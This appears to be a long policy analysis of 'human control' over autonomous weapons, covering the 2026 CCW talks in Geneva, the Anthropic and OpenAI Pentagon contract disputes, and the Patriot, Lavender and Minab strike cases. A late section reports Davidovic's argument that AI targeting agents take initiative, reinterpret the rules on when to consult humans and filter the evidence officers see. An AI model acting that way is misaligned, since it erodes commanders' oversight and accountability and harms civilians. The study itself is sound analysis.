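The December draft did not include the four technical terms. *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* (Acheson, 2026) reports that in January observers commented on the absence of predictability, traceability and reliability. The July draft required all four. In den Bosch kept the paragraph on Thursday with added explanations, although he acknowledged that some delegations did not regard the terms as agreed language in humanitarian law or interpreted them differently. The terms were no longer in the text by Friday night.

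This may be the most serious of the cuts in practice. A crew that cannot predict how a munition will react to an unfamiliar signal cannot judge the attack properly, however careful they are. Investigators who cannot trace why it selected a clinic's transmitter will have trouble working out who made the mistake. Part of the idea survived. In den Bosch told governments the following week that the report required that people be able to understand the weapons' use and anticipated effects in different circumstances. This requirement is useful but less exact, and it gives investigators less to work with after an attack.

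The removal of the reference to ethical considerations matched what at least two other governments wanted. Israel had wanted to shorten the measure on command and assessment to its first sentence, which did not mention ethics. China wanted to remove the end of the same measure, where the December draft had put the reference. The United Arab Emirates was flexible about the reference but did not want anyone to treat ethical considerations as additional legal obligations.

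Removing design and development also weakens the phrase, because a crew can set a small search area for a munition on the day of an attack but cannot add a data link to it. The American directive's rule on human judgment applies to a weapon's design, and the December draft similarly required states to take its prohibitions and measures into account in "the design, development, and use" of autonomous weapons. On design, at least, the Geneva text therefore ended up weaker than the policy of the United States, one of the governments that Human Rights Watch holds responsible for the cuts.

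Human Rights Watch also complains that the report refers only to humanitarian law instead of international law as a whole, but In den Bosch described it as requiring compliance with "international law applicable in armed conflict". The United States had proposed similar wording earlier in the week, and Norway thought this wording could still include human rights law where that applies during a war. Israel had wanted a reference to humanitarian law alone.

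The consensus rule made such demands hard to resist, because delegations that wanted any agreed report had to accept the cuts or start again without a text. During the final session, Human Rights Watch (2026) had urged delegates to adopt the draft as it stood or a stronger one, arguing that anything less would undo years of progress. Switzerland, Brazil and Belgium warned on Thursday against further dilution. Austria's delegate complained afterwards of "partly fundamental changes" that a few delegations had made at the last minute, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, another machine-made transcript.

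### Whether the phrase creates a legal duty

In the disputes over wording, states also disagreed about whether a requirement for human control would be new law. Australia's delegate said that control and human judgment are a means of complying with humanitarian law, not a separate obligation, and Israel took the same view. Denmark acknowledged that humanitarian law has no explicit rule on human judgment and control, but held that using an autonomous weapon always requires some form of human involvement.

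The Red Cross also based its argument on existing law but drew a stronger conclusion. Its representative agreed that the law does not necessarily require direct control over the weapon itself, but argued that attackers must be able to anticipate, direct and limit its effects in the circumstances of a particular attack, and need measures that make this possible. A crew could therefore satisfy the law without steering a munition, as long as they had confined it tightly enough.

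The distinction between a weapon and its effects is probably the most useful idea from the September debate. It addresses Singapore's point about missile defences, because a crew can limit an interceptor's effects by deciding where and when to activate the system. It also explains why a long search over an inhabited district needs stricter limits or a means of recall. It does not settle how closely a crew must be able to predict those effects, and removing "predictability" from the report made that question harder to answer.

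Belgium feared that the text would merely restate humanitarian law. A Lieber Institute post, *How the UN Bought Time for the World to Understand Autonomous Weapons*, concludes that the final report does little more than that, but finds other value in the process. According to the Lieber Institute, the United States had argued throughout that existing law already requires human judgment where it matters, and that fixed standards of control could disadvantage armed forces against enemies who ignored them.

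Türkiye recorded the narrowest reading of the report before the group adopted it. It understood "control and human judgment" as neither setting a new legal standard nor requiring constant direct control. It read the word "must" in the report as reflecting obligations that each state already has. Türkiye has not joined the 1977 protocol, so it did not want to accept that treaty's rules indirectly. It also maintained that the group's work should not become the basis of a binding agreement.

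A statement like this does not change the report or oblige other governments to share Türkiye's understanding, but it makes it harder for them to argue later that everyone accepted a new duty. The report has weak legal force, since it recommends elements for a possible instrument. Still, states spent a week arguing over the order of three words, which suggests they expected the phrase to have consequences. Norway's delegate recognised the worry that it had the "hallmark of a new legal standard" and would have preferred to address it by agreeing on what the phrase did and did not mean.

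At the preparatory meeting in September, Russia's delegate called human control over these weapons an important element in complying with humanitarian law, but said that states should choose its "specific forms and methods" themselves. Russia saw no convincing case for new restrictions and argued that autonomous weapons could make attacks much less harmful. Unlike the United States, which had objected to the words "human control" while accepting several specific measures, Russia accepted the words but rejected a common standard for what they require. Under this position, a government could say a weapon was under human control because an officer had pressed the launch button, and other states would have no agreed rule to cite against it.

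The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) said it wanted future negotiators to add two of its own limits, the ban on targeting people and the restriction to military objectives by nature. An earlier rolling text had contained the limit on objects. These rules would reduce the need to decide how much human control is enough, because they would exclude many attacks in which a target's status can change quickly.

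### The review conference of November 2026

The expert group recommended that the CCW's Seventh Review Conference consider and endorse the elements, without prejudice to later discussions, and decide by consensus how the work should continue. The conference opened in Geneva on 16 November and ended early on 21 November. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots had asked the conference to give governments one year to negotiate a new protocol.

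Support for negotiations had grown. According to Human Rights Watch, 76 states supported moving to negotiations by September, and 70 of these were parties to the CCW, more than half of its membership. LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), citing The Guardian, reports that over 100 favoured a new treaty by November. Either figure would have been enough under majority voting.

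The conference agreed to "develop" rather than "negotiate" a treaty because some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", its Swiss president told reporters, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Governments in the expert group had also found a word that each side could interpret in its own way. The United States and Russia opposed binding rules. LB.ua, again citing The Guardian, adds that Russia dragged out the talks to resist stronger limits.

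The new mandate gives the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form, including whether it should be a binding protocol, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). The group now has to produce an instrument, not just elements for one. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a "significant achievement" and said a binding text remained possible. She regretted that procedural disputes had kept the conference from reviewing how states carry out the existing convention.

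The Red Cross regretted the lack of a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate". Stop Killer Robots called the new mandate "watered-down", and Yeni Şafak reports that Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch criticised it for not establishing the steps needed to adopt new rules. The criticism is justified because two more years of work could still end in guidelines that each government interprets for itself. Before the conference, Austria had warned that another mandate to deliberate would not resolve the questions left open in the group's last week.

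According to the conference president, the next two years should clarify which weapons humanitarian law allows states to prohibit and which they can regulate instead. Governments also have to decide which measures are compulsory, whether people must be able to intervene after launch, and whether to restore the text cut in September. They can also reopen the phrase "control and human judgment", because the group offered its elements without prejudice to future talks. Any replacement would again need the consent of both the United States and Russia.

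## Human control clauses in AI companies' Pentagon contracts

On 27 February 2026, the Pentagon agreed to the words "human control" in a contract with OpenAI. The same day, it broke with OpenAI's rival Anthropic, which would not let the armed forces use its AI model, Claude, in fully autonomous weapons. In the first week of March, American diplomats in Geneva refused to accept the words "human control".

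### Why Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon had always "prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare". The ban existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not enforce it technically or see directly how the Pentagon used the model.

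In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, took charge of the department's AI work the next month and read the companies' contracts. He told Pirate Wires, in *Inside Pentagon Anthropic Deal Culture Clash* (2026), that he thought the Biden administration officials who signed the first Anthropic deals had not been paying attention.

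That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" provision.

Anthropic's chief executive gave the company's reasons on 26 February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", but that current AI models were "simply not reliable enough" to power them. He said Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on making them more reliable and that the Pentagon had not accepted. His objection rests on reliability, unlike the campaigners' argument from dignity, so it would weaken as the models improved.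 He also defined these weapons narrowly, as those that "take humans out of the loop entirely", so he would apparently have accepted a weapon that a person supervises and can stop.

The Pentagon objected mainly to a supplier setting the limits. At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that other vendors would never hold "veto power" over the department. According to The Next Web (2026), Michael had told Amodei by email that the restrictions were "just not workable" and that "there is no distinction in our world" between defensive and offensive weapons. The second claim is odd because Michael helps to approve new autonomous weapons, and Directive 3000.09 exempts some defensive weapons from senior review.

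Michael's argument about delay was stronger. He told the court that at a December 2025 meeting, Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. An air-defence crew with ten seconds to react would not have time to make that call. Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation, although Amodei had since assured the department that the company had no objection to it.

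The telephone call example shows that exceptions need to be settled in advance, but not that a fixed limit is unworkable. If both sides know before a war that Claude may not select and attack targets alone, commanders can plan to use something else. Some uncertainty would remain, such as whether having one person watch fifty drones takes humans "out of the loop entirely". Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, made a broader argument for the Pentagon's side, that a supplier creates operational uncertainty if it reserves control over lawful military uses of a system the armed forces depend on.

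Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei pointed out that Hegseth was treating Claude as a danger to national security in the first threat and as essential to it in the second. Anthropic refused, and on the afternoon of the deadline President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its technology. Hegseth announced the designation about an hour later and signed it on 3 March. The next morning Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here", but they did not reach a deal.

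### The courts and the market

The Pentagon had designated Anthropic under two laws, and the company challenged both designations. On 27 August the federal court in California struck down the first, along with the wider ban on Anthropic's technology. It found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism and had no articulable basis for believing that Anthropic would sabotage its own model. The court also noted that nobody disputed the Pentagon's freedom to choose another supplier.

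On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the second designation 2–1. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the first law concerns sabotage by an "adversary", while the second covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a system. The majority held that the way Anthropic trained Claude could constrain military operations even if the company had no access to the model after delivery. It also found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's public statements.

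If that finding stands, a company that insists on its own limit when negotiating a human control clause may lose business with other defence contractors as well as its Pentagon contract. Anthropic made a similar argument on 13 October, when it asked the full court to rehear the case (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because, since 2018, the full court has reversed several rulings that favoured the executive (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). There was no public decision by early December.

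Anthropic says it has lost billions of dollars in business because of the exclusion, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. The exclusion evidently did not deter investors, since the company raised $81.3 billion when it listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November, the most any company had raised in a stock market listing.

The next day Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply chain risk, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He said the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities", and complained that Anthropic barred the use of Claude for managing battles and developing weapons. These restrictions are much broader than the two Anthropic was defending in February. Michael may have been thinking of the company's ordinary usage policy, which prohibits designing weapons.

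### What OpenAI's clause prohibits

OpenAI published part of its Pentagon contract on 28 February. The company's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three "red lines", one of which is "No use of OpenAI technology to direct autonomous weapons systems". The contract is weaker than that red line, because it allows the Pentagon to use OpenAI's models "for all lawful purposes" and says they may not "independently direct autonomous weapons" if a law, a regulation or the department's policy "requires human control".

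Unlike the red line, which has no exceptions, the contract clause applies only where another rule already requires human control. Such a rule is hard to find for autonomous weapons. Humanitarian law does not explicitly require human control, and the Pentagon's directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment". According to the Congressional Research Service, the directive's "judgment" does not require manual human "control" of a weapon. The effect of the clause therefore depends on what "human control" means.

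| Meaning of "human control" | Whether the 2023 directive requires it | What the clause would prohibit |
|---|---|---|
| A person steers the weapon or approves each target | No | Nothing, unless another law or policy requires it |
| People can exercise the judgment described in the directive | Yes | Using the model to direct weapons that leave no room for such judgment |
| People limit the weapon's effects, for example by setting a search area | Yes, at least in part | Possibly all independent direction of autonomous weapons |

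The second meaning is probably the most reasonable, because the parties presumably wanted the clause to have some effect and the next sentence cites the directive. On that reading, the clause mostly repeats what the Pentagon already requires of itself. It would still give OpenAI a contractual right, because the company says it could terminate the agreement if the government broke the terms. The third meaning would give OpenAI the strongest protection, and it resembles the Red Cross's view that people can control a weapon by limiting its effects. But the Pentagon would have little reason to accept it, because American diplomats have long resisted the word "control".

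The word "independently" narrows the clause further, because a model that lists radar sites is not directing weapons independently if an officer approves them, however quickly. The same sentence also bars the model from taking over other "high-stakes decisions", but again only where existing rules require a human decision-maker's approval. The directive does not require anyone to approve each target. The condition is easier to meet for nuclear weapons, because the United States committed in 2022 to keeping people in control of decisions to use them.

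### OpenAI's reading and its critics

OpenAI says it is confident that the Pentagon cannot use its models to power autonomous weapons under the agreement. Besides the wording of the clause, it relies on providing its models only through the cloud, running its own safety software, and having engineers and safety researchers with security clearances work with the government. It argues that fully autonomous weapons would need a model that runs on the weapon itself or on equipment near it ("edge deployment") rather than in the cloud.

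This argument is good for a small munition that has to search for radars without a data link, but weaker for a group of drones that stay connected to a distant server. A model in the cloud could assign their targets and send them new orders without any part of it being on board. OpenAI's red line would forbid this because it covers directing autonomous weapons in any way, but the cloud requirement alone would not prevent it.

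OpenAI also describes its staff as being "in the loop". They help the government use the models and improve the safety systems, but nothing in the published terms gives them a role in approving strikes, so they are not in the loop in the usual military sense. OpenAI's software may be able to detect forbidden requests, but a request to rank twelve radar sites looks much the same whether an officer will check the list or a machine will act on it. *Amodei's Leaked Memo Was Right and the Apology Was the Mistake*, a Robo Rhythms blog post, reports that Amodei made a related argument in a leaked memo to Anthropic's staff, that a model cannot reliably determine whether a human is in the loop. Amodei runs a competitor of OpenAI, but the argument does not depend on his motives.

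Still, OpenAI's arrangement has one clear advantage over Anthropic's. OpenAI says that running the models itself will let it verify that nobody crosses its red lines. Anthropic had a firmer ban but could not see whether the Pentagon was complying with it.

OpenAI and its critics disagree most directly about what happens if the rules change. OpenAI says the Pentagon would have to keep to the current standards even if it later relaxed them, because the contract refers to the laws and policies on autonomous weapons "as they exist today". In *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?*, Howard and Versweyveld (2026) concluded that OpenAI's reading appears to be wrong, based on the contract's published language, 150 years of Supreme Court precedent and the leading treatise on American contract law.

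The published wording supports the critics. The phrase "as they exist today" appears in OpenAI's explanation, but not in the part of the contract it released. The contract cites the directive dated 25 January 2023 only in the sentence on testing. The sentence on human control refers to "Department policy" without a date. If the parties had wanted to exclude later changes to that policy, they could have dated it too. An unpublished part of the contract might settle the matter in OpenAI's favour. Even then, the contract would preserve a directive that requires human judgment and never mentions human control.

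OpenAI and the Pentagon amended the agreement after three days, on 2 March, but the amendment dealt with surveillance and left the weapons clause unchanged. It prohibits intentionally using the system for "domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals", and specifies that this includes tracking people with data bought from companies. The new language begins by referring to existing law, but it also describes the forbidden conduct in some detail. A similar amendment on weapons could have prohibited using the model to select and engage targets without a person's approval, whether or not Pentagon policy required that approval.

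### When the Pentagon changes its policy

When a contract clause takes its standard from a policy, its requirements change with the policy, unless the contract specifies the version in force on a certain date. The Pentagon is a party to OpenAI's contract and also writes the policy. If it replaced "appropriate levels of human judgment" with a rule that people need only monitor autonomous weapons, OpenAI's clause would probably require less without renegotiation.

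The policy may already be changing. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) warned that Hegseth's January memo had "apparently" removed the requirement of appropriate human judgment. That probably overstates the memo's effect, since the Congressional Research Service still described the requirement as current in April. But the update that the White House ordered in its June memorandum could change the requirement. The update was still unpublished in early December. A 2023 law requires the secretary to notify Congress's defence committees of any change within 30 days and explain the reasons, but it does not require the same notice to contractors.

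The same White House memorandum orders agencies to terminate contracts with AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026). OpenAI's clause may survive this order because it adds so little to the government's own rules. The company's control over its safety software could be harder to defend if that software blocked a lawful military request.

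Little is publicly known about the clauses in other companies' contracts. In February, more than 100 Google employees asked Google to set limits like Anthropic's on military use of its Gemini models, Fortune reported in *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026). Robo Rhythms reports that the Pentagon signed more AI contracts on 1 May with the same "all lawful purposes" language, and that no technical means of ensuring a human is in the loop has been made public.

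There is a democratic argument for the Pentagon's position, because voters can remove a government but not a company's chief executive. A contract that borrows its standard from public rules can also become stricter when those rules do. If Congress passed the Senate committee's draft defence bill, with its rules on supervision and intervention, American law would require something much closer to human control, and OpenAI's clause could begin to restrict the Pentagon without being amended. However, OpenAI interprets its clause as tied to the rules of February 2026. On that reading, the company would have to rely on the new law itself for that protection.

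## Whether human approval amounts to control

If a person has approved the target, the Pentagon's senior review does not apply, the Geneva draft does not cover the software that proposed the target, and under OpenAI's contract the model is probably not directing weapons "independently". But approval can mean an hour spent studying the imagery or a tap on a screen. Three combat cases, in Iraq, Gaza and Iran, provide some evidence of what approval has involved in practice.

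### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Early on 23 March 2003, local time, a US Army Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both airmen. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry. The Patriot crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when their display showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, heading straight for them. The system sent the aircraft an electronic identification request and got no reply. The crew had about one minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed.

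The inquiry found many contributing causes. Programmers had based the Patriot's criteria for recognising anti-radiation missiles on the many types available worldwide, not on the threat from Iraq, and a Tornado beginning its descent met those criteria. The aircraft's identification equipment had failed without the aircrew knowing. The Patriot battery had not loaded the codes for a second identification mode that all coalition aircraft used. The battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the Patriot crew could not see the wider air picture. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed, but the Army had trained them to engage early and trust the system.

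The crew could have held fire, but nothing on the display gave them a reason to doubt it. US Central Command, which ran the campaign, found no negligence, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). That finding weakens the argument American diplomats later made in Geneva that better training and adherence to procedure could prevent such accidents. The British inquiry found the Patriot crew's training partly at fault, but the crew had followed procedure.

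After this accident, commanders added a safeguard. Hawley (2017), an Army psychologist with more than 35 years' experience of the Patriot, explains in *Patriot Wars* that units left the system in automatic mode but kept the launchers on standby. Nothing could fire until somebody had taken a second look and made a launcher ready.

In April, electromagnetic interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to ready, intending only to prepare for an engagement. The batteries were in automatic mode, which the director either did not know or did not remember, so the order caused a launch. The interceptor's seeker detected no ballistic missile but did detect a US Navy F/A-18, and the pilot died. Central Command's account puts more weight on human error. *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (Ricks, 2004) reports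 Central Command's conclusion that operators at two batteries and a command centre had all mistaken the jet for an Iraqi missile.

The standby rule was a form of control, since the weapon could not fire until a person acted. The rule failed because the person did not understand what the action would do. An Army board recommended reprimanding the director for not aborting the engagement after launch. Hawley considered this a judgment made in hindsight, because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

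The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the secretary of defense, compared the Patriot's nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles with about 41,000 coalition flights. The system's "largely automatic" procedures suited heavy missile attacks but not airspace with so many friendly aircraft. The board judged eight of the nine engagements successful and the ninth probably so, and it did not suggest returning to manual gunnery. But it recommended "more operator involvement and control", with changes to software, displays and training. The Pentagon's advisers therefore treated control as something that could reduce unintended engagements, years before American diplomats argued that the word "control" obscured the issue.

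### Twenty seconds in Gaza

The Israeli case concerns decision-support software. Yuval Abraham's investigation for +972 Magazine, excerpted by Longreads (2024), reported that an AI system called Lavender had marked tens of thousands of people in Gaza as suspected militants, and that early in the war the army gave officers sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists without examining the underlying intelligence. One source said that people typically spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, mainly to check that the target was a man.

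An officer quoted in Opinio Juris' *Lavender Unveiled* (2024) described doing dozens of 20-second target checks a day and having "zero added value as a human". The investigation put Lavender's error rate at about 10 per cent. Checking a target's sex could catch an error if the system had picked out a woman, but it would miss every male civilian wrongly marked as a militant.

The IDF disputed this account in a reply to the Guardian, denying that it uses any AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It described the software as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people it could attack. Its directives require analysts to examine each target independently, and its procedures require a separate assessment of the expected civilian harm and military advantage.

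The two accounts are partly compatible, because the army described what its rules require and Abraham's sources described what officers did. The army's reply gives no review time or rejection rate. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, points out that nobody can fully judge such claims without access to the army's systems. Human Rights Watch (2024) separately found that four digital tools the army used in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations.

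If the reports are accurate, the officers had control in a narrow sense, because each strike needed approval from someone who could refuse it, but they exercised little judgment. The case resembles the hypothetical button-presser that the United States used to argue against "control" in its 2018 working paper. It is just as much a problem for a standard of judgment that counts a recorded approval as evidence that somebody exercised judgment.

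### A thousand targets in a day

The United States struck more than 1,000 targets in Iran in the first 24 hours of the war that began on 28 February 2026, and more than 13,000 in 38 days, according to The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* (2026). Staff used Palantir's Maven Smart System to help plan the strikes. *US military relying on AI as tool to speed Iran operations* (Manson, 2026) reports that the system draws on more than 150 data sources and that its language models included Anthropic's Claude. The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war*, citing the Washington Post and the Guardian, reports that the system suggested hundreds of targets with coordinates, ranked them, recommended weapons and used automated reasoning to evaluate the legal grounds for a strike.

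A Central Command spokesperson told Manson that AI did the initial screening of data so that human analysts could concentrate on verification. The command's head, Admiral Brad Cooper, said in March that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot", according to DefenseScoop. He also said that with AI, processes that used to take hours or days could take seconds.

A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, but this average does not show how long officers spent on each, because many people worked in parallel and had prepared many of the targets before the war. The number of people may matter as much as the time. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that an Army corps using Maven needed only 20 people for targeting work that had required 2,000 in 2003. That is much more efficient, but it probably also leaves fewer people who might notice that something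 is wrong.

On the first day, two Tomahawk missiles hit a girls' school in the town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The Pentagon has not published its inquiry, so the details come from officials who spoke anonymously to Bloomberg. According to *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (The New Indian Express, 2026), which draws on Bloomberg's report, the targeting database still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. The school had been walled off from the military compound, and satellite images showed a playground and sports markings. An analyst noticed some of the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main database.

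The planners therefore saw a military site in their records. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*, also relaying Bloomberg, reports that Maven helped cut much of the work on target lists from hours to minutes. Some Central Command staff expected Maven to catch outdated or inconsistent intelligence. The Pentagon had cut the teams that assess risks to civilians, and no member of those teams reviewed the site. Palantir said it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, and that no evidence showed its software was at fault.

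The New Indian Express rightly stresses that the public evidence does not show that AI chose the school by itself. People had failed to update the record, and a slower staff using only that record could have made the same mistake. The software may have contributed mainly because staff relied on it for a check that its maker says it was not meant to perform. A UN-backed fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, according to the Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*.

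### What experiments can add

These accounts cannot show how often people accept bad advice from a machine, because inquiries begin after something has gone wrong. In an experiment, researchers can vary the advice and count how often people follow it. In 2024 Horowitz and Kahn published an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants identified aircraft and could change their answers after seeing a suggestion from either a human analyst or an AI system.

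People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most. The results also depended on the difficulty of the task, people's confidence in their own ability and the confidence attributed to the adviser.

The result raises a concern for governments that rely on training, because a short course might move operators from healthy suspicion to excessive trust. But the participants were members of the public looking at aircraft on a screen, under no threat of attack and no pressure from a commander. Soldiers may do better because they have practised, or worse because their training rewards speed.

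The Army's tests of Patriot software come closer to real conditions. Hawley wrote in 2017 that crews in these tests still had incidents like those of 2003, especially when events departed from the script. He gave no error rates, and the tests had no comparison group, so the results do not show how much automation added to the errors that trained crews would have made anyway. They suggest that the problem persisted after the first round of reforms.

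### When an agent interprets the evidence

In the cases from Iraq and Iran, people could have found the missing fact by looking in the right place. Davidovic (2026) argues in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain* that AI agents make this harder. She describes agents that use a large language model to break a goal into steps, call on sensors and databases, assess the results and try again. In her example, a commander tells an agent that a hostage may be on one of several trucks. The agent selects cameras to check, detects a little blue matching the hostage's clothing in three images, and reports which truck is most likely to be carrying the hostage.

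Her argument concerns four features of such agents:

- They take the initiative, for example by sending another drone when a picture is unclear instead of asking a person.
- They interpret reports that conflict with one another, and also the rules about when to ask for human input.
- They turn a commander's goal into smaller goals and reorder these as circumstances change.
- They remember earlier missions, so they may accept weaker evidence today because of something that happened last week.

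Each of these decisions affects which target the officer is shown and with what evidence. Davidovic proposes, as a modest minimum standard, that a person's judgment must help explain why this target was hit and not another. She compares the officer to a prosecutor who charges an innocent person because the police withheld video showing the suspect elsewhere during the murder. The prosecutor signed the papers, but the main explanation for the mistake is that the police withheld the video.

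She considers three objections. The first is that people exercise judgment earlier, when they design and test the agent. She replies that an agent that keeps revising its goals and memory can act in ways that neither its developers' intentions nor the commander's would explain. The second is that people can supervise the agent while it works, roughly as in the Pentagon's April 2026 targeting doctrine. She replies that the agent would make far too many small decisions for a person to follow, so a second AI system would have to supervise it, and people would be judging that system's performance instead of the evidence about targets. The third is that a person still makes the final decision, which she answers with the example of the prosecutor.

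The argument is strong against treating a signature as proof of judgment, but it goes a little too far. Generals have always depended on intelligence staff to decide what to show them, and few people conclude that generals therefore exercise no judgment. Unlike an AI system, a staff officer can be questioned and held responsible, and when staff choose the information, human judgment still explains the outcome even if it is not the general's. These differences matter a great deal for accountability but less for accuracy, which depends more on whether the decision-maker can see the underlying evidence and has time to read it. For example, a prosecutor with access to the full police file might have found the video.

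There is also little public evidence on how far armed forces have gone with such agents. Davidovic uses Anduril's battle-management system, Lattice, as an illustration, but says it is unclear whether it relies on a language model at all. Still, in its AI strategy of January 2026, the Pentagon promised to develop agents for battle management and decision support, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", so her concern is plausible.

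### Training, interfaces and pace

The main reply is that armed forces can restore judgment by training people better, designing better displays and slowing down where they can. Even Davidovic considers a ban unrealistic and does not propose one. She wants new testing methods, some fixed rules that no language model may interpret, and limits on how far removed human judgment can be from the outcome.

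Hawley's account of training is especially useful because he argued for it and then watched the Army put it into practice. After 2003, instructors taught Patriot operators to query the system's classifications and added incidents like the two shootdowns to their exercises. But courses did not get much longer, and soldiers still moved on before becoming truly proficient. He thinks crews need to practice on hard, unfamiliar cases instead of drills. He also doubts that training can solve the whole problem, because people are bad at watching a reliable machine for hours and then stepping in within a minute.

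Better interfaces have a similar limitation. After Minab, Palantir gave Maven new functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies, and a person familiar with them told Bloomberg that they had already found some anomalies. They might well have flagged the playground. Some staff had already relied too heavily on Maven, though, and these functions may lead them to check even less. An interface that showed the date of the latest site inspection next to the target, or required the reviewer to open a recent image, would make the reviewer do some of the checking.

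Limits on pace are the most promising remedy for planned strikes on buildings, because the target will not move. The time pressure at Minab came largely from the order for an overwhelming opening assault, not from any threat the school posed. In air defence, delay can be dangerous. Waiting would probably have saved the Tornado, but it could have killed the Patriot crew if the symbol had been right. Hawley also warns that supervising too closely can overwhelm operators when many missiles arrive at once. A sensible rule would therefore distinguish between urgency created by the enemy and by a headquarters.

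### Where judgment and control fail alike

The cases do not consistently favour either phrase. The table gives a rough estimate of whether three changes would have helped, assuming that reports of how Lavender was used are accurate.

| | More time before the strike | A way to call it off after launch | Better information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado | Probably, because the system would have reclassified it | Little, unless the crew had learned of the mistake at once | Yes |
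| F/A-18 | Only if someone had used it to check the track | Possibly; the Army board thought there was enough evidence to abort | Yes |
| Lavender | Yes, if officers had used it to examine the intelligence | Little, because nobody had looked for errors | Yes |
| Minab | Only if someone had used it to check recent imagery | Little, because the planners believed the site was military | Yes |

The Tornado and Minab cases count most clearly against the claim that judgment before a strike is enough, since people apparently decided in good faith but on false information. They count almost equally against control, meaning the power to intervene, because people do not abort an attack they believe to be right. The F/A-18 case is stronger evidence against control, since the safeguard itself triggered the attack, while Lavender, as Abraham's sources described it, is stronger evidence against relying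 on judgment.

Control can include limits set in advance, such as a cap on the number of strikes or a ban on attacking a site without recent imagery. These have the advantage of not depending on an officer to notice a problem at the last moment. But somebody has to choose the limits well and know what they do, as the standby rule showed.

Hawley notes that for about 20 years, US air defences had to operate under an earlier requirement, "positive human control", that nobody had clearly defined. Developers and users confidently claimed to meet it, even when it meant little more than a "warm body" at the console. The same could happen with "appropriate levels of human judgment" or "meaningful human control" if armed forces can satisfy either one by pointing to a person who approved the strike.

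Armed forces could collect some of the missing data, most usefully how long reviewers spend on each proposed target, how many they reject, and how many approved targets later turn out to be wrong. To learn whether AI makes reviewers less careful, researchers would also need to give trained officers the same cases with and without its recommendations, including some with planted errors. Without such a comparison, neither critics nor defenders can show whether people using AI make more or fewer mistakes than people working alone.

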